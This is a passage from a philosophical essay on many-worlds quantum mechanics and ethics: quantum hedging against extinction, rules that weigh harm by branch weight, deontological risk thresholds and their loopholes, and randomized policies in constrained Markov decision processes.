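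That 6% comes from a 27% chance that only the safer option succeeds and a 7% chance that only the riskier one does. The best ratio of the riskier option's weight to the safer option's is (7/27)², or about 0.067. The formula gives some weight to any option that has any chance of being the only one to succeed, however reckless it is, because the square root has infinite slope at zero. Many people who like the idea of a hedge would probably object to that.

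Wallace's theorem doesn't refute the square root outright. His agent knows the quantum state, and so knows how much weight each plan would save. A person who values the square root would then pick the plan that saves more weight, as the weighted sum requires, because a larger number has a larger square root. The two rules start to differ when people don't know a fixed fact. Wallace indicates that his result extends to unknown states, and there the square root leads to the kind of conflict that diachronic consistency rules out.

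Suppose a quantum bit has split humanity into two halves, and only one is safe. People in the other half can either use more quantum bits to save 30% of their own weight for certain, or bet on a digit of π, with a 50% chance of saving all of it and a 50% chance of saving none. If they consider only their own branch, the certain option is worth √0.3, about 0.55, and the gamble is worth 0.5, so they choose the certain option. Before the split, though, they would have preferred the gamble, because its expected value across both halves is (1 + √0.5)/2, about 0.85, while the certain option is worth √0.65, about 0.81.

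They can avoid the conflict by counting the other half even after the split. But if that half had perished, they would prefer the certain 30%, worth √0.15 (about 0.39), to the gamble, worth √0.5/2 (about 0.35). Their decision about their own branch would depend on events in a branch they can neither observe nor affect, which violates state supervenience. Price could answer that people often care about things beyond their reach.

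This way out has another problem. The present branch is only a tiny part of the universal quantum state, and humanity may exist in many branches that split from ours long ago. Suppose our branch has 1% of the relevant weight, and half of the remaining 99% will survive whatever we do. The square root is almost a straight line over the small range that our decisions affect, so the hedge's gain falls from about 10% of the value of saving our whole branch to about 0.06%. The hedger could keep the larger figure only by treating the present branch as the whole. But someone who does this after every split will again be in conflict with their earlier self.

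### Reasons for caring most about the first survivors

Commenters on Sempere's post offered two comparisons in support of a concave function. In one, a perfect duplicate of the *Mona Lisa* would be worth less than the original, and perhaps a second surviving humanity would likewise add less value than the first.

A duplicate painting adds little partly because both copies serve the same public. Anyone can look at either, and scholars can study the survivor if a fire destroys the other. Branches share no public, so people in a doomed branch get nothing from a humanity that survives in another. The only part of the comparison that still applies is the idea that it is good for a kind of thing to exist, apart from any benefit to anyone. Some people believe this about art, species and languages, and they could consistently believe it about humanity.

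The comparison also assumes that the branches contain duplicates. Two branches that have just split are nearly identical, but their later generations will be different people with different histories. If the second humanity adds less value only because it repeats the first, the discount should shrink as the branches diverge. The hedge needs the branches to differ enough to meet different fates, but the more they differ, the weaker this argument for hedging becomes.

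The other comparison was to a trolley problem in which the people on the tracks are one's own family. Besides wanting to save as many as possible, a person might care a little that at least one of them lives. A surviving relative can remember the dead and carry on the family's line. After a split, survivors in another branch can't mourn the victims because they don't know about the catastrophe, but they do carry on everything humanity had achieved before the split. This comparison is therefore better than the one with the painting.

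However, it justifies giving up only a little expected surviving weight for the hedge. Suppose value equals surviving weight plus a bonus of 0.05 if anything survives. In the case with a 50% risk, the split raises the expected bonus from 0.025 to 0.0375. A person with these values would give up only about 1.2 percentage points of expected surviving weight for the hedge, whereas someone who valued the square root of surviving weight would give up about ten. If a little weight would survive anyway, the bonus is already secure and the hedge adds nothing.

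The LessWrong post about giving one alignment organization the full amount in some branches assumed that a second utopia adds less value than the first. This may be right for a civilization's art or knowledge, but it is harder to believe about people's lives. A child who would have grown up in the second utopia loses just as much if that branch dies out, however many children grow up in the first. An agent who thinks mainly of such losses will count them all, and so will go back to valuing the branches by their weighted sum.

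### Guaranteed survival and guaranteed catastrophe

Guaranteeing that some branches survive often means guaranteeing catastrophe in others. In the AI investment example, the quantum coin saves half the branches, by weight, but makes catastrophe nearly certain in the other half. The commenter who gave that example suspected that if it is good in itself that a good thing happens somewhere, it should also be bad in itself that a bad thing happens somewhere.

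If a person minds the first losses as much as they prize the first survivors, the two attitudes can cancel exactly. This happens when value is √w − √(1−w), where w is the surviving weight. Value is then 1 if everything survives, −1 if everything perishes and 0 if half the weight does. At a 50% risk, the expected value is 0 with or without the quantum bit. An even split also leaves it unchanged at any other level of risk, as long as both branches face the same risk. Somebody who minds only the first losses, and measures value by −√(1−w), will think the hedge harmful, because at a 50% risk the bit lowers their expected value from −0.5 to about −0.604.

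A defender of the hedge therefore needs a reason to treat survival and extinction differently. One reason could be that an empty future contains nothing good but also nothing bad. On that view, the first surviving branch creates something valuable, while the first lost branch only fails to create it. This is plausible for generations who will never be born. It is much weaker for the billions of people alive when the catastrophe comes, because they die in the lost branches, and it fails for catastrophes that leave people alive in misery.

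Another worry about such catastrophes is that spreading the risk makes it more likely that at least one branch suffers one. Suppose each of ten branches has an independent 1% chance of ending in a lasting tyranny. The expected weight under tyranny is 1%, the same as if all ten shared one fate. But the chance that at least one branch ends in tyranny is 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 9.6%, compared with 1% if they shared one fate. An agent who cares most about how bad the worst branch is therefore has reason to keep the branches alike.

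Vinding rejects this extra dread in *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation May Not Have Significant Ethical Implications*. He argues that we should minimize expected suffering whether there is one world or many, and that a small probability of something terrible is equally worth avoiding in both cases. He adds that extreme caution about one danger may lead us to neglect larger ones. This is the weighted sum again, applied to suffering, and by that measure spreading the risk does neither harm nor good.

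People who depart from the weighted sum need not give the worst branch priority. In a conversation with Sean Carroll quoted in *Inequality Penalty*, a guest says each person can decide how much weight to give the worst-off or best-off of their possible selves, because only one will be actual. Carroll then realizes he has to reconsider this for many-worlds, where the worst-off self is actual too. Price suggests that a believer in many-worlds might refuse to knowingly let any successor fall below some floor for the sake of modest gains to others. The same person might happily play lotteries in which most successors lose a little and one wins the jackpot.

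The survival hedge fits neither pattern well. It differs from the lottery because the losers lose everything, but the survival of half of humanity is far more than a modest gain. Someone who adopts the floor would still have to decide whether knowingly sending half the weight to near-certain ruin is worse than risking the ruin of everyone.

One argument for more spread does hold when outcomes are judged by the weighted sum. A commenter imagined that saving the world takes 500 units of progress and that the current course yields 100. An extra 100 units would then be useless, and a 1% chance of reaching 500 would be better than the certainty of falling just short. That is a good reason to take risks when the situation is desperate. But the gamble raises the expected surviving weight from 0 to 1% with or without many-worlds, so ordinary dice would work as well as quantum bits.

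### How far branches differ already

The hedge is also pointless if branches already differ enough that some would survive without it. One of the commenters who raised this objection thought that, with so many branches, a single split was astronomically unlikely to determine whether there were any survivors at all.

The number of branches is not well defined, so "so many branches" is a loose expression. The useful quantity is the weight that would survive without help. Suppose humanity's fate depends on a fixed fact that has a 50% chance of being bad, but ordinary quantum noise saves some of the weight even if it is bad. Under the square root, splitting once between two independent facts of this kind gives the following gain.

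| Share of the weight that noise saves in the bad case | Gain in expected value from the quantum bit |
|---|---|
| None | 0.104 |
| 1% | 0.080 |
| 10% | 0.042 |
| 50% | 0.006 |

If a tiny weight of branches would survive even without a deliberate split, the gain from splitting is hardly reduced, but a hedger who cares only that something survives no longer has a reason to split. If a substantial weight would survive anyway, the deliberate split adds little.

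There is good reason to think that ordinary noise eventually makes branches differ a great deal. Wallace thinks branching comes mainly from chaotic systems, such as the weather, in which tiny differences grow quickly.

One commenter pointed to the constant jostling of molecules in living cells, and took quantum effects to be a large part of this motion. In the brain, the jostling shifts the timing of nerve signals and sometimes determines whether a nerve cell fires. The commenter guessed that people in different branches would behave noticeably differently within weeks, and that some crucial decisions would differ within years. When the body makes eggs and sperm, single molecular machines cut and rejoin the parents' DNA, and the same jostling affects where they cut. Different children would then be born in different branches, and human societies would diverge substantially within a few hundred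 years at most.

These periods are informed guesses, and nobody has measured how quickly human societies diverge between branches. If the guesses are roughly right, most of the people who decide the outcome of a catastrophe two centuries away will differ from branch to branch. But if a catastrophe depends on a decision next month, the officials, the evidence and the habits of mind will be nearly the same in all the branches that form before then, as Ward argued.

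Sempere's side of the discussion replied that different details can lead to the same end. Someone who scores slightly worse in a school exam often ends up with the same career. On this view, extinction by a misaligned AI may be an attractor, a condition that a system reaches from many different starting points. The researchers and the weather would be different, but people would still build the AI. Avoiding extinction would take a large, deliberate effort. Quantum accidents alone could prevent it only through something like a series of fatal aneurysms among the first researchers to work out how to build the AI.

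A commenter answered that the surviving branches needn't be so strange. If people are seriously uncertain about a big decision, there will be fairly ordinary branches in which they decide each way. An attractor can also defeat the hedge, because a pull towards catastrophe strong enough to erase the effects of different leaders and inventions may also erase the effect of one randomized grant or policy. The hedge adds most when a decision could change the outcome but ordinary noise would hardly ever change the decision.

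Decisions by computers may fit that description better than decisions by people. Engineers design digital circuits so that small disturbances don't change a 0 into a 1, and a program that starts from the same inputs and the same seed should repeat its results. Language models still often give different answers to the same question, partly because they usually choose each next word by a weighted draw using pseudorandom numbers. But the answers can vary even when the operator has the model always take the most likely word instead.

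Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab investigated this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025. With the draw switched off, they asked a large model from the Qwen family 1,000 times to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman. They got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which are words or parts of words. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 gave it as New York City.

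He and his colleagues traced the variation to rounding. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the number of requests can change the order in which the chips add up numbers. Because computers round their sums, a different order can give a slightly different total, which occasionally changes which word is likeliest. When they rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

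The immediate cause is therefore not quantum, because with the same batch and the same order of addition, the chips would produce the same text in every branch. Quantum noise may still enter indirectly, because the size of a batch depends on when other people send their messages and how quickly those messages arrive. Branches that separated some time before a request could get different answers to it. But a difference in wording, such as "Queens" instead of "New York City", may have no effect on anything that matters, since Queens is part of the city.

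## Rules that weigh harm by branch weight

Anyone who cares about branches in proportion to their weight can write a rule that also weighs harm by branch weight. A death that occurs only in branches with a small total weight then counts as a small harm, and the rule forbids an act only if the weighted harm is large enough. There are two ways to make this rule precise.

A limit on the weighted sum multiplies the harm in each branch by the branch's weight and adds up the results. If w is a branch's weight and h is the harm in it, measured here in deaths, the rule permits an act only if

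w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … ≤ L,

where L is the largest sum the rule tolerates. A cap on harmful weight leaves out the size of the harm. It adds up the weights of all the branches in which anyone dies, and permits the act only if the total is no more than some figure c.

For the machine that kills Ana on one of 128 strings, the weighted sum is 1/128 of a death and the harmful weight is 1/128, or about 0.8%. The two numbers match only because there is a single victim, and they differ for other machines that read the same seven bits.

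| Machine | Weighted sum of deaths | Harmful weight |
|---|---|---|
| Kills Ana on one string | 0.0078 | 0.78% |
| Kills 100 people on one string | 0.78 | 0.78% |
| Kills Ana on 100 strings | 0.78 | 78% |

A cap of 1% permits the machine that kills a hundred people on one string, because the cap ignores how many die. A limit of 0.01 deaths permits only the machine that kills Ana on one string. Defenders of the cap could lower it for larger harms, say to L/n for an outcome that kills n people. The cap would then agree with the limit whenever a plan has just one harmful outcome. Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, points out more generally that varying a threshold with the seriousness of the wrong amounts to multiplying seriousness by probability and choosing a cutoff.

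The cap has to apply to the total weight, which stays the same when a branch divides. Branches go on dividing after Ana's death, and each piece soon has far less weight than 1/128, so a cap on each branch separately would permit every killing.

The weights also have to be relative to the branch in which the agent acts, which is already a minute part of the universal quantum state. If a rule capped the absolute weight of harmful branches at one in a million, it would permit an ordinary shooting, because the gunman's whole future weighs less than that. The agent should therefore divide every weight by the weight of the present branch, so that the weights of all the branches that follow from the act add up to 1.

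### The same odds with ordinary dice

Under these rules, a risk scores the same whether it comes from quantum bits or from ordinary ignorance. Compare Ana's machine with one that reads its seven bits from a sealed seed, so that she dies in either all of the weight or none of it, and the owner can't tell which. A rule that guides this owner has to allow for ignorance, and the natural way is to multiply each possibility's probability by the harmful weight it would bring. The sealed machine then scores 1/128 × 1 and the quantum machine scores 1 × 1/128, which is the same. If a sealed coin decided whether the syringe held poison, and quantum bits decided whether to use it, the score would be 1/2 × 1/128, or 1/256.

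The owner of the quantum machine might object that it is certain to stay under a cap of 1%, whereas the sealed machine has a 1 in 128 chance of breaking the cap completely. A rule that required certainty about harmful weight would favor quantum bits. But it would also forbid almost any risk that depends on a fact already settled, such as a hidden fault in a car's brakes, while permitting an equal risk that depends on a photon. Ana has no reason to welcome this difference, because her prospects before the reading are the same with either machine.

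On the textbook reading of quantum mechanics, 1/128 is the chance that Ana dies. Carroll concludes in his Literary Hub excerpt that people should plan as if they lived in one random world that obeys the Born rule, and an agent who follows a weight-based rule plans this way. The owner's defence that Ana dies in only 0.8% of the branch weight is therefore the same defence as that of anyone who takes a 0.8% risk with another person's life, such as someone who, for money, points a revolver with 128 chambers and one bullet at a stranger and pulls the trigger.

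### How much risk a prohibition can tolerate

Few people would accept that plea, but a rule against killing has to tolerate some risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* asks how someone who thinks killing an innocent person is always wrong should judge an act that has a tiny chance of killing one. Tarsney (2018) points out in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* that a ban on every such risk would forbid nearly everything, while a ban only on acts certain to kill would forbid almost nothing.

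Tenenbaum gives an example in which the level of risk clearly matters. A driver has to get food to a town with a famine. The only quick route crosses farmland where children often play, and the truck is too tall for the driver to see them. Driving across is normally wrong, but during the harvest, when the adults strictly keep the children off the land, it seems right, and perhaps required, although the driver still can't be certain that nobody is there.

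A common proposal is therefore that the prohibition doesn't apply below some threshold of probability. Robert Nozick considered roughly this view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), with a threshold that varies with the seriousness of the right at stake, but as Tenenbaum notes, he also raised difficulties for it. One difficulty is that any threshold looks arbitrary. Tarsney asks why an act with a 0.28 probability of breaking a promise should be strictly ruled out, when there would be nothing wrong with it at 0.27.

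In his own answer, he derives a threshold from a modest principle, which forbids picking an option if another is at least as likely to reach every level of worth and more likely to reach some level. He represents breaking an absolute duty as infinitely bad and fulfilling one as infinitely good, with ordinary gains in between. Suppose Ana's neighbor would gain 20 by switching on a machine and 5 by leaving it off, and the machine has probability p of killing her. Leaving it off is worth at least 20 only if it fulfils a duty, which has probability p. Switching it on is worth at least 20 only if nobody dies, which has probability 1−p. When p is one half or more, leaving it off is at least as likely to reach every level and more likely to reach some, so the principle forbids switching it on.

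This threshold would forbid a machine that kills Ana on a single quantum bit, but not one that needs two. Tarsney grants that one half is implausibly lax for the gravest wrongs, since a judge shouldn't ignore a 49% chance of punishing an innocent person. He offers one half as a minimum standard that other principles may tighten, and the derivation gives no reason to choose a stricter threshold such as 1% or one in a million.

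An arbitrary threshold may do little damage with ordinary risks, since people seldom control them precisely. A quantum device gives its owner that control, because each extra bit halves the weight of the harmful branches. The owner can therefore bring the weight of a killing below any threshold above zero.

### Small risks that add up

Suppose the rule caps harmful weight at one in a million for each act. Ana's seven-bit machine gives a weight almost 8,000 times the cap. Nineteen bits would still exceed it, with a weight of nearly two in a million. Twenty bits give 2<sup>−20</sup>, or 1 in 1,048,576, just under the cap.

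The owner now runs the twenty-bit machine a million times, each time with a different bystander in Ana's place. The expected number of deaths is 1,000,000 / 1,048,576, or about 0.95. The weight of the branches in which at least one person dies is

1 − (1 − 2<sup>−20</sup>)<sup>1,000,000</sup> ≈ 61%,

and two or more people die in about 25% of the weight. At one run a second, all this takes less than twelve days, and every run obeys the rule. A limit of one millionth of a death per act has the same gap.

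The loophole is more obvious if the agent wants to kill someone. A hired killer who is forbidden to shoot Ana could point the twenty-bit machine at her and run it until she dies. After about 4.8 million runs, which take eight weeks, Ana is dead in branches that carry 99% of the weight.

Tenenbaum describes the same manoeuvre with guns. A man concludes that he may not shoot Mary with a six-chamber revolver even after he takes out two of its six bullets. He then considers firing six revolvers at her, each with one bullet, or 220 guns, each with one bullet in 200 chambers. The chance that Mary dies is about two thirds in all three cases, and he gains nothing by dividing the risk among more guns. The loophole comes from applying a threshold to each act separately, so ordinary dice would serve the hired killer as well as quantum bits do.

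### Keeping a running total

The obvious fix is to add up harmful weight across acts. If the lifetime limit were one in a thousand, the owner could run the twenty-bit machine 1,048 times before having to stop.

The total has to include the risks of earlier runs that turned out harmless, even though an owner in a branch where every earlier run was harmless may feel entitled to subtract them. The hired killer is always in such a branch when about to run the machine again, because the killing stops as soon as Ana dies. If those risks were subtracted, the killer's total would return to zero after every run that Ana survived.

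It is less clear whose acts belong in the total. A million owners who each run the machine once cause the same expected deaths as one owner who runs it a million times. Tarsney uses a similar comparison to argue against absolute prohibitions. He supposes that a person may save ten others at a 1% risk of killing an innocent person. If so, a thousand people may each take such a risk independently, although the chance that at least one innocent person dies is then 99.996%. It seems to follow that one person may take the same thousand risks over a lifetime. To deny this, we'd have to give everyone a lifetime budget of moral risk and forbid a person who has used it up from attempting a rescue that someone else may attempt.

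That would be strange to tell a surgeon near the end of a long career, but not to tell the machine's owner, whose earlier runs rescued nobody. A running total is more reasonable for risks people create for their own gain than for risks they accept to help others.

If the limit of one in a thousand on total harmful weight resets each year, that weight can reach about 5% after fifty years. A company can outlast any fixed period, and it can also set up subsidiaries, each with its own unused limit.

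Philosophers discuss the problem of adding up through a case introduced in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006). Two skiers are about to set off separate avalanches that will each kill ten people, and the only way to save each group is to shoot the skier who threatens it. The rule permits killing a deliberate attacker but never an innocent person, and nobody knows whether either skier is acting on purpose. Suppose the rule forbids shooting when the chance of killing an innocent person is above 10%, and each skier has an independent 9% chance of being innocent. The rule then permits shooting each skier, but it forbids shooting both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 17%. The problem gets worse if the agent could hit both skiers with a single bullet.

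Tarsney replies that a prohibition applies to each choice separately, and that a series of permitted choices is also permitted. He treats firing the single bullet as two choices if the agent could also have shot either skier alone. If the agent can only shoot both or neither, there is one choice, and the 17% applies to it. He calls this result extremely counterintuitive, but thinks every other option open to an absolutist is worse.

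Tarsney's reply, when applied to the twenty-bit machine, permits a million runs. It also permits pressing one master button that sets off a million machines, as long as the panel also has a separate button for each machine. Someone who wanted to use this loophole would only have to leave those buttons in place. Tarsney's own case differs because his agent doesn't create the doubt about the skiers and has a separate reason for each shot, while the machine's owner creates the risk and decides how many parts to divide it into.

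Another reply is to add up the risks to each victim separately. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) argue in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* that the threshold view avoids the dilemma if the prohibition rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. Neither skier can object to the risk to the other. If we add up risks this way, the hired killer breaks the rule because Ana can object to all the runs aimed at her, but the owner who chooses a new bystander each time doesn't, because each bystander can object to only one run.

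Tenenbaum rejects the individual test because of another case. Someone wants to drive to a shop for running shoes, but a virus in the car will escape during the trip. At any moment, exactly one person in the world isn't immune. The virus will pass from person to person until it reaches someone who isn't immune, and will kill that person. The risk to each individual is about 1 in 7 billion, yet a death is almost certain, so surely the driver should stay at home.

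Quantum bits can spread the risk of being killed over many people. For example, a machine could use twenty bits to pick one of 1,048,576 people and kill that person. Each person's risk is below one in a million, but somebody dies in every branch. A weight-based rule forbids this machine because the branches with a death carry 100% of the weight, and the weighted sum of deaths is one. A rule based only on each person's risk would permit it.

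Tenenbaum's own test adds acts together unless the series is a different kind of act from a single act with the same risk. Any system of criminal courts will almost certainly punish some innocent people over the years, but setting one up is different in kind from punishing one person who is probably innocent. Firing many guns at Mary isn't different in kind from firing one. By this test, the million runs of the machine should count as a single act with a harmful weight of 61%. This is the best of these answers for deliberate randomizing, because it treats the pieces as one act. But it depends on a judgment about what the agent is doing, which can't be made by adding up weights.

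An agent could avoid this difficulty by balancing weighted harm against benefits instead of comparing it with a threshold. A million runs would then count the same as 0.95 of a death, however many people shared them and however long they took. But a large enough gain would outweigh the harm, so the agent could kill for it. Tarsney makes the same objection to theories of duty that rely on expected value, arguing that they lose most of what made them distinctive.

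### Before and after the reading

Suppose Ana's machine only displays the seven bits, and the owner has to press a second button to kill her. Before the reading, the plan's harmful weight is 1/128. In the branch where seven zeros appear, the owner has to divide that by the branch's own weight, which is also 1/128. Pressing the button now has a harmful weight of 100%, so any cap below 100% forbids it.

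An owner who assesses each step will therefore switch on the machine but will not kill Ana if it shows seven zeros, so she lives in every branch. If the owner could foresee this, killing her was never a real part of the plan.

If the rule assesses the whole plan instead, it allows the owner to press the second button, because that step belongs to a plan that met the 1% cap before the reading. But the owner in that branch would be killing a particular person for certain, and the only excuse would be that the victim is alive in the other 127 branches. Carroll's physicist, who had already seen "down", had no reason to give up a dollar because a counterpart was getting a million. Restraint in other branches seems an even weaker reason to excuse a killing in this one.

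Tenenbaum thinks the reading matters because what people know partly determines which acts they can intentionally perform. Before the reading, the owner can endanger Ana, and afterwards the owner can kill her. These are different acts, and different rules apply to them.

The owner can escape step-by-step assessment by automating the last step. If the machine kills Ana as soon as it reads seven zeros, the only act left to assess is switching the machine on, which has a harmful weight of 1/128.

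There is some reason to treat the automated case differently. A nurse may give a vaccine that kills one patient in a million when she can't tell who will die, but she may not give it to a patient she knows it will kill. By the same reasoning, the owner might be allowed to start a process with a small risk, but not to finish it once the victim is certain to die.

But the vaccine protects the people who bear its risk, while Ana gets nothing in return for hers. The nurse also can't find out which patient will react badly, and would skip that patient if she could. The machine's owner could learn the result without giving anything up, by leaving the last step to be done by hand. Tarsney considers an absolutist who would permit killing some innocent people to save many, but only if the killer avoids learning their names, and finds that position extremely implausible. Automating the last step is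 a similar way of avoiding knowledge, since the owner never has to decide about Ana while knowing the result.

Suppose the automated machine waits ten seconds after the reading and has a stop button. An owner who sees seven zeros and doesn't press the button has surely broken a rule against killing, even though they do nothing after the reading. Removing the button beforehand doesn't make the owner's conduct any better.

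Under the rule, switching on the automated machine should therefore count the same as firmly deciding to press the second button. Some automatic devices are still acceptable. People install automatic fire doors, which might injure someone, because nobody can stand at every door during a fire. Automation is suspect when a person could have made the last decision just as well and the rule would have required them to refuse.

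This condition goes beyond counting weight, since it would forbid Ana's machine even under a cap of 1%. Without it, step-by-step assessment protects Ana only from owners who don't automate the process. Step-by-step assessment also fails to limit repeated small risks if the agent counts only the future of the present branch, because each run then starts again with a weight of 1. Whole-plan assessment forbids the million runs if the plan includes all of them, but it lets the owner press the second button. An agent therefore needs both kinds of assessment and a memory of past runs.

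### Real pain at low weight

More basically, Price asks why a branch's low weight should make harm in it any less serious. This objection applies even if the rule counts every act and every step.

In Price's example, a shark bites off a swimmer's right leg at Bondi Beach. A hospital offers to replace it with a mirror-image copy of his left leg. The risks are small, and the swimmer is inclined to agree. Then he learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body, take the copy's good right leg and leave a legless twin in another ward. When the twin wakes up and complains, the staff will show him the consent form he remembers signing. Price is much less happy about this than about a small risk to himself, and he is no happier if the other ward is in a branch of very low weight.

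In a single world, there's a good reason to worry less about unlikely victims. A patient who accepts a small risk of losing both legs is confident that the legless patient will never exist, and if all goes well, he is right. Price suggests that in practice people treat a very small probability as zero, as though the victim were imaginary. That would explain the appeal of a cap. On the many-worlds view, however, the victim certainly exists. As Price puts it, pain in a low-weight branch is "real pain, despite its weight". The Ana who dies is as real as the 127 who live, and unlike the swimmer's twin, she never consented.

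Greaves had already suggested that low-weight successors are just as real as others but that there is less of them. Price responds that he can't see why his concern for someone's welfare should depend on how much of them there is. He also asks why a rule against deliberate harm should be sensitive to a degree of existence when it isn't normally sensitive to how often the harm occurs.

*Set Theory and Many Worlds* (Tappenden, 2023) explains weight differently, by treating the universe as a set of many universes that look alike on a large scale but differ microscopically. A measurement divides the set into subsets, and a branch's weight is its subset's share of the whole. With a quantum die, each result has a share of one sixth. Tappenden identifies this share with objective probability. A person can then be certain that all six results will occur and still have a degree of belief of one sixth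 in seeing any particular one.

If he is right, low weight is the same quantity that makes people worry less about a risk in a single world. But he doesn't claim this answers Price's case. He notes that when a treatment has a small chance of making patients much worse, the cured patient can be sure that someone else is suffering because of the patient's decision. He thinks it isn't obvious that many-worlds is free of moral puzzles.

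A stronger reply to Price is that if weight made no difference, the owner would have no reason to prefer a machine that kills Ana on one string to one that kills her on 127. Before the reading, Ana and anyone who cared about her would very strongly prefer the first machine. Almost every act, including staying in bed, also leads to somebody's suffering in some branch of tiny weight. An agent who gave all these people equal consideration could hardly choose between any two acts.

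Price could accept that weight affects how bad an act is and still deny that low weight makes it permissible. That seems to me the right place to stop, except that a threshold makes harm in branches below it count for nothing. This is hard to defend when the victim is certain to exist. The argument for multiplying harm by weight supports counting Ana's death at 1/128, or at 2<sup>−20</sup>, but not rounding either figure down to zero.

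### Rule-based ethics and other branches

Carroll expects deontologists to be untroubled by branching. Kant required people to act only on principles they could will as universal law. In Literary Hub's excerpt, Carroll suggests replacing "a universal law" with a law that holds in all branches, which he thinks would leave our judgments about particular acts unchanged.

He is right about rules that assess the agent's principle. In Tenenbaum's account of Kant, such a principle connects circumstances, means and ends. The owner's principle might be to kill Ana for the gain whenever the bits are seven zeros. The owner has this principle before reading the bits and keeps it in all 128 branches, even though the circumstances arise in only one. Adding thirteen more bits makes the circumstances rarer but does not improve the principle. A Kantian who rejects killing for gain can reject this principle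 without knowing any branch weights.

Carroll's conclusion also holds for weight-based rules, though for a different reason. These rules do depend on outcomes, but they use weight exactly as a single-world rule uses probability, so believing in many-worlds doesn't change which acts they permit.

It fails for absolutists who tolerate small risks of killing but forbid any act that is certain to kill. In a single world, running the twenty-bit machine once carries a small risk of killing Ana. On the many-worlds view, it is certain to kill her in a branch of small weight. If that counts as a certain killing, the absolutist has to forbid almost everything people do. If it doesn't, "certain" must mean that she dies in branches that together carry all the weight, and the absolutist has adopted a weight-based rule.

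Tappenden's distinction between what will occur and what a person will observe gives the owner little defence. The owner could be certain that the killing will occur and give a probability of only one in a million to observing it, but a rule against killing concerns what people do to others, whether or not they see it happen.

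## Expected-harm limits in machine learning

A computer program can arrive at randomized harm without anyone seeking a loophole, unlike an owner who keeps adding bits to a machine until a killing fits under a threshold. If its designers set it to earn as much as possible while keeping average harm under a cap, the best solution may be to do the harmful thing some of the time, and a good optimizer will find it.

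The standard model of an agent that makes one choice after another is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state, picks an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is the agent's rule for picking actions, and a stochastic policy gives each action a probability. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost to each step. As *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the problem, the agent has to find the policy π that

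maximizes J<sub>r</sub>(π) subject to J<sub>c</sub>(π) ≤ d,

where J<sub>r</sub> and J<sub>c</sub> are the expected total reward and cost, with later steps counting for less, and d is the cap. In reinforcement learning, a program learns such a policy by trial and error. A self-driving car, for example, might earn reward for reaching its destination and incur costs for collisions and traffic offences.

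### The smallest case

Suppose a policy chooses once between a harmful action, with a reward of 1 and a harm of 1, and a safe action, with a reward and harm of 0. Expected harm is capped at 0.1. A policy that takes the harmful action with probability p has an expected reward and an expected harm of p, so the best policy within the cap takes the harmful action with probability 0.1. A policy that can't randomize must take the safe action and earn no reward, because the harmful action would exceed the cap.

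The cap gives the agent a reason to randomize. If the designers instead imposed a penalty of λ for each unit of expected harm, the harmful action would be worth 1 − λ and the safe one 0. The agent would always do harm if λ were below 1 and never if λ were above 1. At λ = 1, it would be indifferent between the two actions and would gain nothing by randomizing.

Many training methods for constrained problems use a penalty for harm and adjust it until the policy meets the cap. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains why finding the right penalty isn't enough. In the smallest case the right penalty is 1, and at that penalty the policy that does harm 10% of the time and the policy that always does harm are both among the best.

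The post gives an example with two states, left and right, where only the first step counts. An agent that starts on the right can only stay there, and scores 1 for reward and 1 for safety. An agent that starts on the left can stay, scoring 0 for both, or move right, scoring 1 for reward and −1 for safety. The average safety score must be at least 0. Suppose the agent starts on the left 60% of the time. If it always moves from there, its average safety score is −0.2, which breaks the rule. If it always stays, its average reward is 0.4. The best policy is to move in two thirds of the cases where it starts on the left, which gives an average reward of 0.8 and an average safety score of exactly 0.

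The good scores on the right offset the harm on the left. An agent that is already on the left and applies the rule afresh can't count those scores, so it must stay. This is the same conflict between whole-plan and step-by-step assessment that arose with Ana's second button. Operations researchers have known of it for decades. According to *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996), limits on expected frequencies can make the only optimal policy violate Bellman's principle of optimality, which requires the rest of an optimal plan to be optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. Limits on each individual run don't cause this problem.

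### How much randomness a cap requires

Larger problems need little randomness. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Ross, 1989) proved that an agent with K caps on long-run average costs never has to randomize in more than K states if the numbers of states and actions are finite. Eitan Altman's 1999 book became the standard reference on constrained Markov decision processes. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) uses two of its theorems to show that, for trials of fixed length, some optimal policy likewise has no more random actions than there are constraints.

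The proof uses linear programming. Let x(s,a) be the share of time the agent spends in state s taking action a. Total reward and total cost are weighted sums of these shares, so the problem is linear. It has one equation for each state, which balances arrivals and departures, and one inequality for each cap. The problem has an optimal solution at a corner of the permitted region, and with S states and N caps, at most S + N shares are above zero at a corner. Each state the agent visits uses at least one of these shares, which leaves at most N for extra actions. *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) gives a short version of this proof. In the smallest case, S and N are both 1, and the two shares above zero are 0.1 and 0.9.

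A program that handles a million situations under one cap can therefore follow a fixed rule in all but one of them. It may need to randomize only once. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026), a paper about scheduling sensors, constructs an optimal policy that makes a single random draw at the start. The draw picks a deterministic policy, which the agent follows from then on. The number of policies to pick from is at most one more than the number of independent caps that bind.

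Using a single random draw for many choices can concentrate the harm. Suppose an agent faces the smallest choice 1,000 times, and each harmful action kills one person. If the agent makes a fresh draw each time, with a 10% chance of the harmful action, about 100 people die, usually between 80 and 120. If it draws once at the start and applies the result to every choice, there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 die and a 90% chance that nobody does. The expected number of deaths is 100 under both policies, so a cap on expected harm allows both or neither.

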